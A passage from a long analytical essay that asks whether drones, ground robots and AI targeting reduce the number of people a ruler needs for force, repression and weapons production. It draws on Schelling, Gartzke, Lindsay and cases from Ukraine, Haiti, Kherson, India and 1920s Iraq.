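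Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media. If the 3rd Assault Brigade's 2% combat share held across the whole army, about 2,200 of the 111,377 missions from January through August would have been combat missions. But the brigade may not be typical, and units may define combat differently.

Bidochko attributes the demand for robots to the last few kilometres of the supply route. Lorries unload well behind the front, and soldiers move the goods by pickup, then by motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally on their backs. Drones watch the whole way. Robots replace people on the most dangerous stretch and save them a lot of walking. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a month a year later. Soldiers would need 10,000 trips to move 300 tonnes if each carried 30 kilograms at a time.

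Robots also carry wounded soldiers back from the front. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, one drove about 12 kilometres to a casualty along a route too heavily mined for ordinary vehicles. During the 12-hour mission, a drone hit the robot and its operators briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived. Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him out, and an army could hardly have made that many attempts with human rescuers.

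These figures partly support the forecast in Perkins's Modern War Institute article that armies would automate support work first. If force were easier to automate than support work, one might expect ground robots to spend more of their time fighting. But the figures are weak evidence about force in general, because aerial drones already do so much of Ukraine's killing that a ground robot may be more useful carrying water. Armies also need supplies carried whether or not machines do the shooting.

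Machines that carry supplies and casualties are better evidence about dexterity. They can drive a crate across a field, but people have to load it and lift it off, or strap a casualty down. Sustaining a force therefore takes both carrying, which today's machines can do, and handling, which they mostly can't. This helps premise 3, since carrying used to take thousands of soldiers. But it doesn't put force ahead of the factory in automation, because conveyor belts and driverless carts have moved parts around factories for decades, and handling still needs people in both places.

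### Does AI make human judgement matter more?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay think war will also keep needing people for their judgement. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes the human element in war more important. They divide a decision into four parts, which a Georgia Tech summary lists as data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a picture is a tank. Judgement means deciding what is worth doing, given one's goals and values.

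Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, illustrates the difference between prediction and judgment with a weather forecast. A program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, the data and judgment used with it become more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Companies can often supply the data and agree on what they want, but in war the enemy hides the data and changes his behaviour, and allies, generals and politicians disagree about the aim.

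Lindsay then considers eight conditions under which machine learning works well, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include plentiful examples to learn from, clear feedback, and a task that doesn't change quickly. He says war meets few of them, though he grants that armies tolerate error more readily than many businesses. The last condition is that the task needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility, but Lindsay points out that war is still physically demanding and that its equipment keeps breaking down. He therefore expects automation to work best in the most bureaucratic parts of an army, such as personnel and supply, and suspects that fully autonomous robot armies may be impossible.

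In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. He pointed out that military software became reliable only because people repaired it in use. The navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam technicians left notes about faults on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile defence system would have had to work the first time, in a war lasting perhaps an hour. Today's drone war gives programmers much more practice because they can fix failures within days, but people still have to make those fixes.

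Goldfarb and Lindsay make a convincing case for the value of judgement, but a much less convincing one about how many people exercise it. A general who directs 10,000 drones makes highly consequential decisions, but the 10,000 pilots he no longer needs have no part in them. If AI moves judgement from many soldiers to a few commanders, Goldfarb and Lindsay can be right about its importance while premise 3 is also right about the number of people involved.

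Lindsay's reasoning also implies that AI should work better against a government's own citizens than against a foreign army. He expects automation to succeed where institutions are stable and records are good. A state usually knows far more about its own population than about an enemy's army because it has identity cards, phone records and street cameras. Its officials may also disagree less about the aim. His description of AI as automated prediction has become outdated since 2023, however, because newer systems also plan and carry out tasks.

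Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) call judgement both an organisational strength and a strategic liability in the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the argument. If an army depends on a few people's judgement, its enemies have a reason to deceive or kill those people.

### Ferguson on why big wars need many people

Michael Ferguson, a US Army major and historian, doubts that a major war would require fewer people. In *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), he argues that when two technologically equal states fight for survival, each finds ways to counter the other's machines, and both then need masses of people to attack or to hold their defences. A small army with excellent machines may beat a weak opponent quickly, but it has no reserve of soldiers if the machines perform poorly.

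Much of Ferguson's evidence consists of failed forecasts. After 1945 American newspapers wrote of "push-button warfare", but by 1950 American soldiers were in foxholes in Korea. In 2017 a British intelligence analyst predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. American commanders hoped technology would spare them large occupation forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the US eventually had more than 100,000 troops in each country. Ferguson also notes that the Soviet Union used about 600,000 soldiers to put down Czechoslovakia's rebellion in 1968, four times as many as Russia first sent into Ukraine, a much larger country.

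Past failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that the next forecast is wrong. Ukraine offers evidence for both sides, because few infantrymen hold its front but its army has hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Ferguson's argument is weaker for repression, because an unarmed population isn't a technological equal. The Czechoslovak case still counts against the idea that repression needs few soldiers, although the Soviet Union may have sent so many partly to discourage resistance and deter outside help.

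Ferguson adds that removing soldiers from the battlefield makes the remaining people more attractive targets. An enemy who can't stop a drone may go after its operators, mechanics or designers. In 2024 American and German intelligence services foiled a Russian plot to kill Armin Papperger, the head of a German arms company that supplies Ukraine. A ruler with few technicians would have to protect them well, since each would be hard to replace.

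### One commander, many machines

Autonomy could let far fewer people operate the same number of drones. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at CNAS, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that 10,000 remotely flown drones need about 10,000 people to fly them. With autonomy, one person could send out 100 drones with a single instruction. Pilots also take time to train, while a developer can copy a program at almost no cost.

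Autonomy could also remove layers of command. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons, companies and battalions because no commander could give orders to 10,000 people individually. Scharre compares this with football, which would need a very different organisation with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. Networked robots could coordinate directly, so a commander might need fewer of the officers who now pass on orders, interpret them and sometimes object to them.

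In the kind of control Drake describes, the operator would tell a group of drones to search one area or follow up a sighting in another, and software would fly them and keep them out of each other's way. The operator would still authorise attacks. This would sharply reduce the number of pilots without a similar reduction in the number of decisions to attack, so the person who approves attacks might become a bottleneck or start approving them without much thought.

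Scharre thinks some people will still have to stay near the front, because short-range radio links are easier to protect than long ones. He also recalls that the inventor of the Gatling gun, a forerunner of the machine gun, hoped it would save lives by reducing the number of soldiers, but machine guns later helped kill enormous numbers of soldiers in the First World War.

Scharre's view of judgement is close to Lindsay's. A computer might learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than a person can, but whether a man with a rifle is an enemy depends on local habits and on what he has just done. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm, partly because he distrusted the new satellite system and thought a real attack would be much larger. A program might have relayed the warning. Scharre expected only isolated uses of autonomous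 weapons over the following five to ten years, mainly because armies were hesitant to use them. Severini reports autonomous drones in Ukraine, which suggests that a war can overcome this hesitation sooner.

AI may already be shrinking the staffs that choose targets. Emelia Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources, to match the work of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting staff in exercises. It needed about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, and the comparison leaves out the engineers who maintain the software. But even a tenfold reduction, rather than the reported hundredfold one, would mean 200 people doing the work of 2,000 without the help of robot hands.

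The sociologist Anthony King is more sceptical. He interviewed 123 insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel for his book *AI, Automation, and War*. According to Jacobin's review, *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, he found that AI supports the people who make planning and targeting decisions but does not replace them. His finding is compatible with Probasco's figures, because AI support can make a small staff as productive as a large one.

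Human approval can also become a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant. The Israeli army disputed the account and said that analysts examined targets independently. If the officers were right, the army chose to do without much of the judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay consider so valuable. A ruler who doesn't mind killing the wrong people needs fewer people to check targets.

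### Rules on autonomous fire

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first version, says officers often speak of keeping humans "in the loop" but that this is not official policy. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the police.

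Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group of experts had until the end of 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement, and the UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by the same year. In December 2024, 166 states in the General Assembly voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one state can block a text. Many governments want to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest, while the United States and Russia have resisted a new treaty.

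Even a successful agreement under that convention might do little for citizen leverage. The convention covers international and civil wars but expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government could therefore use autonomous guns on a crowd without violating the convention, though it could still be violating human rights law.

Some AI companies have set their own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That may still permit a lot of autonomous use, because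 the department's directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the department can change its own policy. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Such limits could make it harder for an army to replace its planners and analysts, who work with text and maps. They matter less for the drone itself. The Fourth Law trained its own software to follow vehicles, and a government could do the same without help from the companies that make large language models.

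### Could a ruler coerce the support crews?

Even if the weapons need few operators, the people who arm, charge and repair them can refuse, just as soldiers can. A weapon that chooses its own targets may still need people to refuel it. If a drone unit's mechanics go home, its drones can fly only until their batteries run down or they need repairs.

If the mechanics at a base refuse to work, the ruler can't credibly threaten them with that base's drones, because the mechanics would have to prepare the drones themselves. He could use drones from another base, but if the mechanics there also refuse, he has nothing to threaten anyone with. If they cooperate, he may have started a civil war within his own forces.

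A ruler could use drones to coerce the crews who maintain them, because a charged drone doesn't need a mechanic until it lands. With a stock of ready weapons and a small loyal group, he could coerce the crews of one base, use their drones to coerce a second, and so on. Rulers have long done something similar with rifles, when each soldier obeyed because he expected the others to shoot him if he didn't. Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people who have to be loyal at the start. The crews could defeat the plan by all refusing at once before the ruler had built up his stock, but they would have to trust one another.

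Coerced people may also work badly. A guard can easily see whether a man is carrying boxes, but not whether he has fastened a connector properly. A quarter of the drones in Jajcay's unit failed before take-off, and accidental faults could explain this. A reluctant mechanic could hide deliberate faults among so many accidental ones. The ruler could punish whole teams for failures, but he might lose skilled people he can't quickly replace. He could instead hire more inspectors, who would also have to be loyal.

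Good pay would probably work better than threats. On the figures above, Ukraine's whole drone branch is about 22,500 people out of 900,000, and a government that only wanted to control an unarmed capital might need far fewer. It could recruit them from one region or party, house them separately and pay them several times the usual wage. They could use their leverage to demand more money or back a rival, but they would have little reason to use it to help their fellow citizens.

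With dexterous robots, the ruler would no longer need mechanics. But a robot that could replace a drone's motor in a workshop could also fit one on an assembly line, so by the time these weapons could be maintained without people, many factories might not need manual workers either.

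## What can be compelled by destruction and threat alone

A government with loyal drone crews still needs the drones to achieve what it wants. Premise 4 of the inversion claim is that destruction and threat are enough to achieve what a ruler wants from force. Whether they are depends on what he wants people to do, because frightening them out of a street is much easier than frightening them into a day's careful work.

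### Taking something and making people give it

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling separates brute force from coercion. Brute force seizes, expels, confines or destroys, and it works if it is stronger than whatever resists it. Coercion relies on the threat of pain, so hurting people helps the coercer only if they, or others who hear of it, change their behaviour to avoid more.

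Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, uses a mugging to illustrate the difference between coercion and taking by force. A mugger who demands money is using coercion because the victim still decides whether to hand it over, whereas one who knocks the victim out and searches his pockets simply takes it. Searching pockets requires dexterity, which the mugger doesn't need if the victim hands over his wallet. In principle, then, a machine without hands could use threats to get people to do anything their own hands can do, which is why threats matter so much to the inversion claim.

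According to Schelling, a threat works only if the victim knows what is demanded and expects to suffer if he refuses and to escape harm if he complies. Someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey. Killing is also a poor way to get anything that only the victim can supply. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is. The captive says nothing, and the pirate's mate laughs because the captive couldn't tell them if he were dead.

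In the second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling also distinguishes deterrence, which stops people from acting, from what he calls compellence, which makes them act. Deterrence is simpler. A guard who threatens to shoot anyone who crosses a line can wait indefinitely, and the line shows what he forbids. Each day that he leaves alone the people who haven't crossed, they have more reason to believe he will keep doing so. Compellence needs a deadline, and the demand is often vague. "Go back" doesn't specify how far, and "cooperate" could mean almost anything. People also have to believe that giving in won't just bring another demand.

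The table applies these conditions to five things a ruler may want, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Task | What people must do | How the ruler knows they have done it | What keeps them safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people out of a zone | Stay away | The zone is empty | Distance |
| Drive them from an area | Leave | The houses are empty | Distance |
| Disperse a crowd | Leave, and not return tomorrow | The square is empty | Distance, for the time being |
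| Make them work or pay | Keep doing it, and do it properly | Somebody checks the work or the money | The ruler's word |
| Arrest and hold them | Come quietly and stay | Somebody searches and guards them | The ruler's word |

People ordered to leave can protect themselves by getting out of the weapon's range, so they do not have to trust the ruler, and a camera can show that they have gone. People ordered to work or submit to arrest have to stay within range, so they are safe only if the ruler keeps his promise not to harm those who obey.

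A sentry gun suits the simplest message, "keep out", because people can see where it stands and learn how far it reaches. A drone is harder to interpret. If one hovers over a market, its operators may be looking for thieves, warning everybody to go home or choosing someone to kill. They can add a loudspeaker or drop leaflets, but they can't easily hear an answer. Automatic fire makes a threat more credible because it doesn't depend on a guard's willingness to shoot. But if the software can't distinguish a man who is walking away from one who is advancing, people have less reason to believe that obeying will keep them safe, so poor recognition is a practical problem even for a ruler who doesn't mind killing innocent people.

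### When only one side risks lives

Schelling remarks that a driver can't use the threat of a collision to make an unmanned vehicle give way. Gartzke's theory of automated war starts from the similar idea that, for most of history, people who hurt others risked harm themselves, which restrained them. Remotely operated weapons remove much of that restraint from the side that has them.

Gartzke expects governments to use force more often and over smaller matters, because they risk few casualties and need less political support. The fighting should last longer and be less decisive. The weaker side can't win a battle against machines, so it avoids battles and waits. It may also doubt its opponent's determination, because a government that sends only robots hasn't shown that it would accept any serious loss. Destroying replaceable robots achieves little, so the weaker side looks for people to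 attack, including civilians. Gartzke recalls that President Clinton withdrew American troops from Mogadishu after the forces of the Somali warlord Aidid killed 18 Americans.

One-sided destruction does not guarantee obedience either. Gartzke points out that bombing Iraq in 1991 did not make Saddam Hussein withdraw from Kuwait. Coalition ground troops had to drive his army out.

Some of this would change if a ruler used the machines at home. He might lose his office or his life in an uprising, so nobody would doubt his determination. But he would also live among the people he was threatening. If they couldn't damage his drones, they might attack officials or the drone crews' families, and he would need guards for all of them.

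Gartzke also expects ground robots to matter more politically than aircraft. Holding down a population takes a lot of labour, which he thinks helped to end European colonialism, and he says heavy bombers are "pretty poor at crowd control". Cheap robots that could patrol might make occupation attractive again, and would make it cheaper for elites to repress people at home. He calls the link between automated force and the future of democracy highly speculative. The argument is strongest if an occupying army mostly patrols, but soldiers and police also search houses, question people and take prisoners.

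### Driving civilians out of Kherson

Machines can already keep people out of a zone, as the SM-70 and South Korea's sentry guns suggest. Driving people from their homes is harder, because they have to give up something they already have. The clearest evidence that drones can do it comes from southern Ukraine, where the Dnipro River separates the two armies. In May 2025 UN-appointed investigators concluded that Russian drone units had been attacking civilians since July 2024 in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the Ukrainian-held bank (UN Geneva, 2025). By October the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) had found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres. It had interviewed 226 people and identified where 247 videos of the crimes it describes were filmed, but Russia had answered none of its 35 written requests.

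Local authorities told the Commission of Inquiry that the attacks had killed over 200 civilians, injured over 2,000, and damaged or destroyed almost 3,000 houses. Drone operators chased people along streets and struck houses after seeing signs of life in them. One woman stopped hanging out her laundry because it would show that somebody lived there. The operators also attacked fire engines, repair crews, electricity substations and generators. One ambulance was repaired, then hit again 12 days later. In an earlier press release, the Commission quoted a woman who had left the settlement of Antonivka after the buses stopped, the shops closed and the number of drones rose from a few a day to as many as five an hour.

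Schelling describes landlords using a milder version of this method. They rarely drag tenants out, because they can turn off the water and electricity and wait.

The threat met Schelling's conditions unusually well. Telegram channels close to the drone units told residents to leave, and one posted a map labelling Kherson a red zone. Anyone who moved out of range didn't have to trust the attackers to keep a promise. Thousands left, and some areas emptied almost completely. Those who stayed were mainly older people, people who couldn't move easily or afford to leave, and those with relatives or property to look after. A humanitarian worker told the Commission that even these residents had started to leave.

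But the drones still depended on people. They carried live cameras, their operators chose the targets, and the Commission identified some of those operators by name or unit. Artillery did part of the damage, and the campaign had already lasted more than a year. The Russian army also stayed across the river, so it gained no control of the places it emptied. The method could suit a ruler who wants land without its inhabitants, but a ruler who depends on taxes would lose revenue by driving people away.

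### Drones against gangs in Haiti

Haiti is a harder test because the people under attack are armed and want to stay. In March 2025 its government began using explosive drones against the gangs that controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. A task force under the prime minister's office carries out the strikes with Vectus Global, the security company of Blackwater founder Erik Prince. *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (Carroll, 2026) reposts a Haitian Times survey that counts about 200 private contractors and about 10,000 police officers for a population of more than 12 million.

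The drone killings in Haiti took few people to carry out. Human Rights Watch counted 141 drone operations by January 2026, or about three a week, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). These killed at least 1,243 people, nearly nine per operation, IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026) reports. EWN's *Haiti gangs under pressure but adapting to crackdown* cites UN figures of at least 3,497 deaths from all anti-gang operations over nearly the same period, so drones caused roughly a third of them. The pattern fits Gartzke's expectation that governments will use force more readily when they risk fewer of their own people. The drones reached districts where the police had become weak or absent.

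The drones had much less effect on territory. In the third quarter of 2025 the gangs made no advances within the capital and lost some neighbourhoods, but they spread through rural areas, according to HaitiLibre's *3rd quarter 2025, 1,247 people killed and 710 injured* (2025). UN experts later credited a combination of drones, other security operations and self-defence groups with slowing the gangs in the capital, and found that gang leaders had begun to avoid public appearances and social media, AFP (2026) reports. Yet by March 2026 the security forces had still not captured a major gang leader, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026), and the gangs still held about 90% of Port-au-Prince. The task force used a police raid to recapture an important telecommunications tower in September 2025, according to the Star-Telegram.

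Larger gains came only after more people arrived. At the end of 2025 the UN-backed force in Haiti had 981 troops, well under half its goal (Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland, *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds*, 2026). Its successor, the Gang Suppression Force, began operations in June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations reports, and El Salvador sent some 2,500 troops in October. In November, police and the task force entered the Martissant district with armoured vehicles and explosive drones, in the first significant operation there since gangs seized the area five years earlier (ABC News, *Heavy fighting erupts in Haiti as armed forces fight gangs*, 2026). Two weeks later, Haitian and Salvadoran forces and Vectus retook a power plant and the Coast Guard headquarters in nearby Carrefour (ABC News, *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian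 gangs as many celebrate*, 2026).

Drones may have weakened the gangs before these attacks, so the attacks don't prove that the drones were useless. But after about 20 months of strikes, the government still needed people to enter a district and hold it.

Schelling's conditions help explain why the strikes didn't frighten more gang members into giving up. A drone that kills a man at a party gives him no chance to leave his gang, and the survivors don't learn what would have saved him. Staying away from gangs didn't guarantee safety either. Small Wars Journal cites a UN count of 60 people without gang ties killed in drone and helicopter operations. They included four children playing in a street in September 2025 when drones struck a nearby party that gang members were attending.

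The gangs used such deaths to strengthen their hold on neighbourhoods, offering to pay for funerals and medical treatment. The UN Panel of Experts on Haiti, in its *Interim report* (2026), reports that the gangs also used children in combat and as shields. By the second quarter of 2026, explosive drones caused only nine of the 95 casualties among people without gang ties that BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti, attributed to security operations. The low number may reflect fewer strikes or greater care. The UN had not heard of any official investigation into casualties from security operations, according to Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026).

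### Tear gas on the road to Delhi

A crowd usually has fewer weapons than a gang and less reason to stay than people in their own homes, but it can return after being dispersed. In February 2024, farmers from the Indian state of Punjab set out for Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. Police in neighbouring Haryana blocked the highway at Shambhu with concrete and barbed wire, and dropped tear gas on the marchers from drones, which could reach people far behind the front of the crowd. The farmers ran from the gas, covered their faces with wet cloths, flew kites to try to snag the drones, and returned.

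The barricades and the large number of police probably did more than the drones to keep the farmers from reaching Delhi. Instead of going home, the farmers camped at the state border for 13 months, until Punjab's own police detained their leaders and cleared the site in March 2025.

Tear gas is a weak test of what armed drones could do, since live fire would almost certainly have emptied the road much faster. But killing protesters can also draw larger crowds. In September 1978 Iranian soldiers shot dozens of people in Tehran's Jaleh Square, and the monarchy fell five months later, though the army's disintegration contributed to that. Still, a government can keep a few drones above a square for months by swapping their batteries, whereas keeping thousands of police officers there is expensive and exhausting. For a ruler willing to kill, dispersing crowds therefore supports premise 4 almost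 as well as keeping people out of a zone.

### Making people work and pay

Threats can extract money. ABC News cites a UN report that gangs once demanded about $380 from people traveling the road through Martissant. But the gangs had men there to stop the vehicles and take the cash. A modern state needs fewer collectors, because employers and banks can transfer taxes electronically. A drone could punish someone who doesn't pay, but clerks or software would first have to work out what he owes and check whether he has paid.

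Work is harder to compel than payment because its quality matters, and a ruler would have as much trouble spotting bad work by coerced factory workers as by coerced drone mechanics. The threat also has to continue for as long as the ruler wants the work, and each worker has to believe that doing it well will keep him safe.

Britain tried to rule Iraq with aircraft and few troops in the 1920s. Suppressing a revolt in 1920 had cost it about £40 million and required a large army of British and Indian soldiers. In October 1922 the Royal Air Force took charge of the country's defence with eight squadrons. When a tribe defied the government, officials typically gave its leaders a demand, such as paying a fine or handing over rifles, and a deadline. If the tribe refused, aircraft bombed its villages and herds until it gave in. These were compellent threats of the kind Schelling later described,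 with a demand, a time limit and a promise that the bombing would stop if the tribe complied.

The policy cut British military spending in Iraq from more than £20 million in 1921–22 to a small fraction of that within a few years, and Britain kept control until it granted independence in 1932. This is the best historical evidence for premise 4, because a few hundred airmen could threaten villages that would otherwise have required columns of marching troops.

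However, the British never ruled by aircraft alone. They also had armoured cars, locally recruited troops, a new Iraqi army and police, and intelligence officers who lived in the districts and reported which tribes were causing trouble. Aircraft drove the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud out of Sulaymaniyah, but troops had to occupy the town, and he kept rebelling until he surrendered in 1931.

Taxes were particularly hard to collect by bombing. In late 1923 the air force bombed tribes around Samawah that had defied the government and not paid their taxes, killing 144 people by the count at the time. Bombs could punish a tribe for not paying, but they also killed the animals it might have paid with. The airmen could rarely tell which family was responsible, so they punished whole villages. A drone with a good camera and access to tax records could threaten one person at a time, which would make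 obedience more worthwhile, but it still couldn't check whether that person's work was any good.

### Surrendering to a robot

To arrest someone, a machine has to make him go where he doesn't want to go. Schelling notes that police often do this with a "come-along" hold, which hurts only if the prisoner resists, so he walks to jail himself. A drone can do something similar from a distance. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its operators dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines.

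In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. An exploding robot had hit a Russian dugout in the Kharkiv region. As another approached, the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and aerial drones guided them to Ukrainian troops. The brigade had a reason to publicise its success, and similar attempts that ended in death would rarely be reported. Even so, the case shows that people can obey a fairly complicated demand from machines. The soldiers obeyed because they expected the people operating the machines to understand the sign and spare them. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise a surrender by itself, and soldiers would have to trust it to do so.

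Once a prisoner arrives, someone has to check him for weapons, restrain him if he changes his mind, and feed him. Searching, arresting and guarding require hands and the ability to tell one person from another. In occupied parts of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region, Russian authorities wanted to expel particular residents. According to the Commission of Inquiry, officers arrested and interrogated them, searched their houses, confiscated their documents, and blindfolded some and drove them to a checkpoint. Drones could empty villages near Kherson, but they could not have picked out these residents, questioned them and taken their passports. The Gang Suppression Force likewise needed people on the ground to arrest 40 suspects in the Sarthe district of Port-au-Prince in December 2026. According to the UN human rights report that Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland quote, police operations against individuals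 should aim only at arrest and detention, whereas many of Haiti's drone strikes could count as targeted killings.

### If fear is enough

A defender of premise 4 can reply that a ruler doesn't need to arrest many people if everyone is afraid enough. Schelling similarly argues that a prison meant to deter crime is more successful the fewer people the state has to lock up. He also notes that Denmark suffered little physical damage in the Second World War because the threat of violence had made the Danes submit. A ruler who can kill anyone from the air might need to kill or exile only a few opponents to make nearly everyone else obey, and could leave his prisons almost empty.

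Threatening force can work well if a ruler wants only quiet. An order to stay off the streets is easy to understand, and most people can obey it. But fear produces obedience only if punishment depends on what people do, so the ruler has to know who is organising against him. Police have traditionally found out by arresting people and questioning them, and a suspect killed from the air can't be questioned. Phone records, cameras and software that reads private messages can replace some of those interrogations without requiring any dexterity, so better surveillance would make the threat more effective.

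Fear is much less useful for getting willing cooperation than for keeping people off the streets. Arendt thought that violence could secure obedience but never create power. A ruler who lives off oil may not need most of his subjects to cooperate, but one who depends on factory workers, engineers and tax officials does, and he may get little useful work out of them by terrifying the country. Automating the factories would reduce his need for cooperation, so premise 4 becomes more plausible as production depends less on people.

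## The factory that supplies the weapons

Premise 5 of the inversion claim is that factories can't automate until dexterous machines arrive, while states can obtain the weapons before then. But if people assemble those weapons by hand, a ruler who has replaced soldiers with a small, loyal drone crew still depends on the workers who build the drones.

### How automated factories are

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists the main Chinese buyers as electronics firms (96,400 robots), carmakers (78,900),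 and metal and machinery firms (78,700).

Robots are still scarce compared with workers. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has the most, with 1,066, or about one for every nine employees, and Germany has 469. The world's stock of robots grew by 9% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate and the workforce stayed the same size, the world would reach South Korea's present density in about 23 years. Even at that density, South Korean factories still employ millions of people.

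These counts understate machines' share of the work, because they leave out machines built for a single job, such as looms, presses and bottling lines. A brewery with no robots may fill its bottles almost entirely by machine. In electronics, machines place tiny components on circuit boards far faster than any person could, and then people plug the boards into the product.

Humanoid robots are supposed to take over this remaining handwork, but few of them work in factories yet. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while all the American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. Many of those went to laboratories and schools. In the best-known factory trial of that year, at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots loaded sheet metal for welding, which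 is closer to carrying parts than to fitting them together. The robotics federation says in The Robot Report that humanoids need human-level dexterity and productivity to fill gaps in the workforce. Vision of Humanity also cites a Stanford finding that robots fail nine in ten everyday tasks, but it predates the rapid improvement of autumn 2026.

### Factory and force on the same measures

Neither the factory nor the use of force is clearly more automated when measured by the share of work that machines do. Machines weld cars and destroy targets, but people still do most of the wiring and make most of the arrests.

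Crew need is harder to compare, because there is no agreed way to equate gearboxes made with lorries destroyed. It is still possible to compare how fast crew need falls, and a drone factory is a good example. At Vyrii Industries, a Ukrainian company, one person used to assemble four to six drones a day, which is 80 to 120 minutes each in an eight-hour day. *A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026) reports that the company then set up an assembly line on which nine workers each do one step, such as building the frame or installing the wiring. An inspector at the end of the line sends faulty drones back to the assembler who made the mistake. A finished drone leaves the line every three minutes, so each one takes 27 minutes of labour, excluding the inspector's.

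Vyrii cut its assembly labour by between 66% and 78% without using any dexterous robots. One company's account of its own success is weak evidence, but it fits the history of manufacturing, in which better organisation and simple machines have repeatedly reduced the labour needed for each product. By comparison, the labour that Ukraine's drone branch needed for each soldier hit seems to have fallen by only about 17% during the first half of 2026.

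Some factories operate more independently than most weapons. The Japanese company Fanuc, which uses robots to make robots, has reportedly left parts of its plant running unattended for up to 30 days at a time since the early 2000s. In an UnHerd essay on drones and political power, Kingston (2025) points to Chinese "dark factories" that need so little supervision that their owners leave the lights off. A small drone, by contrast, needs a fresh battery in less than an hour. Mines can wait for years, and a sentry gun with mains power could watch a fence for weeks, but each does only one simple thing.

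The first half of premise 5 is therefore too strong. Some factories ran unattended before anyone flew an FPV drone into a tank. But most drone assembly is handwork that still needs people.

### Millions of drones a year

Unlike a rifle, which lasts for years, an FPV drone destroys itself on its first successful attack, so an army that replaces riflemen with such drones needs a constant supply from factories. Kingston argues that political power comes from the ability to make a gun as well as from the gun itself, and that strikes and walkouts have let workers influence the people who own industry. On this view, citizens could lose their leverage as soldiers but keep some as makers of weapons.

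Vision of Humanity puts Ukraine's output in 2025 at nearly five million drones of all kinds. In July 2026 President Zelenskyy said the country was making 10 million a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, told RBC-Ukraine in November that Ukraine would make eight to nine million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers, winged drones or interceptors.

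A rough check supports Firsov's estimate. Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of Ukrainian arms makers, told RBC-Ukraine in August that the armed forces received three million FPV drones in 2025, and that by April 2026 deliveries had passed 92% of the previous year's volume. That is about 2.8 million drones in at most four months, an annual rate of at least 8.3 million. Fedirko counts more than 160 companies making FPV drones, with a combined capacity of over eight million. Horowitz and colleagues' forecast of five to six million robotic systems now looks too low.

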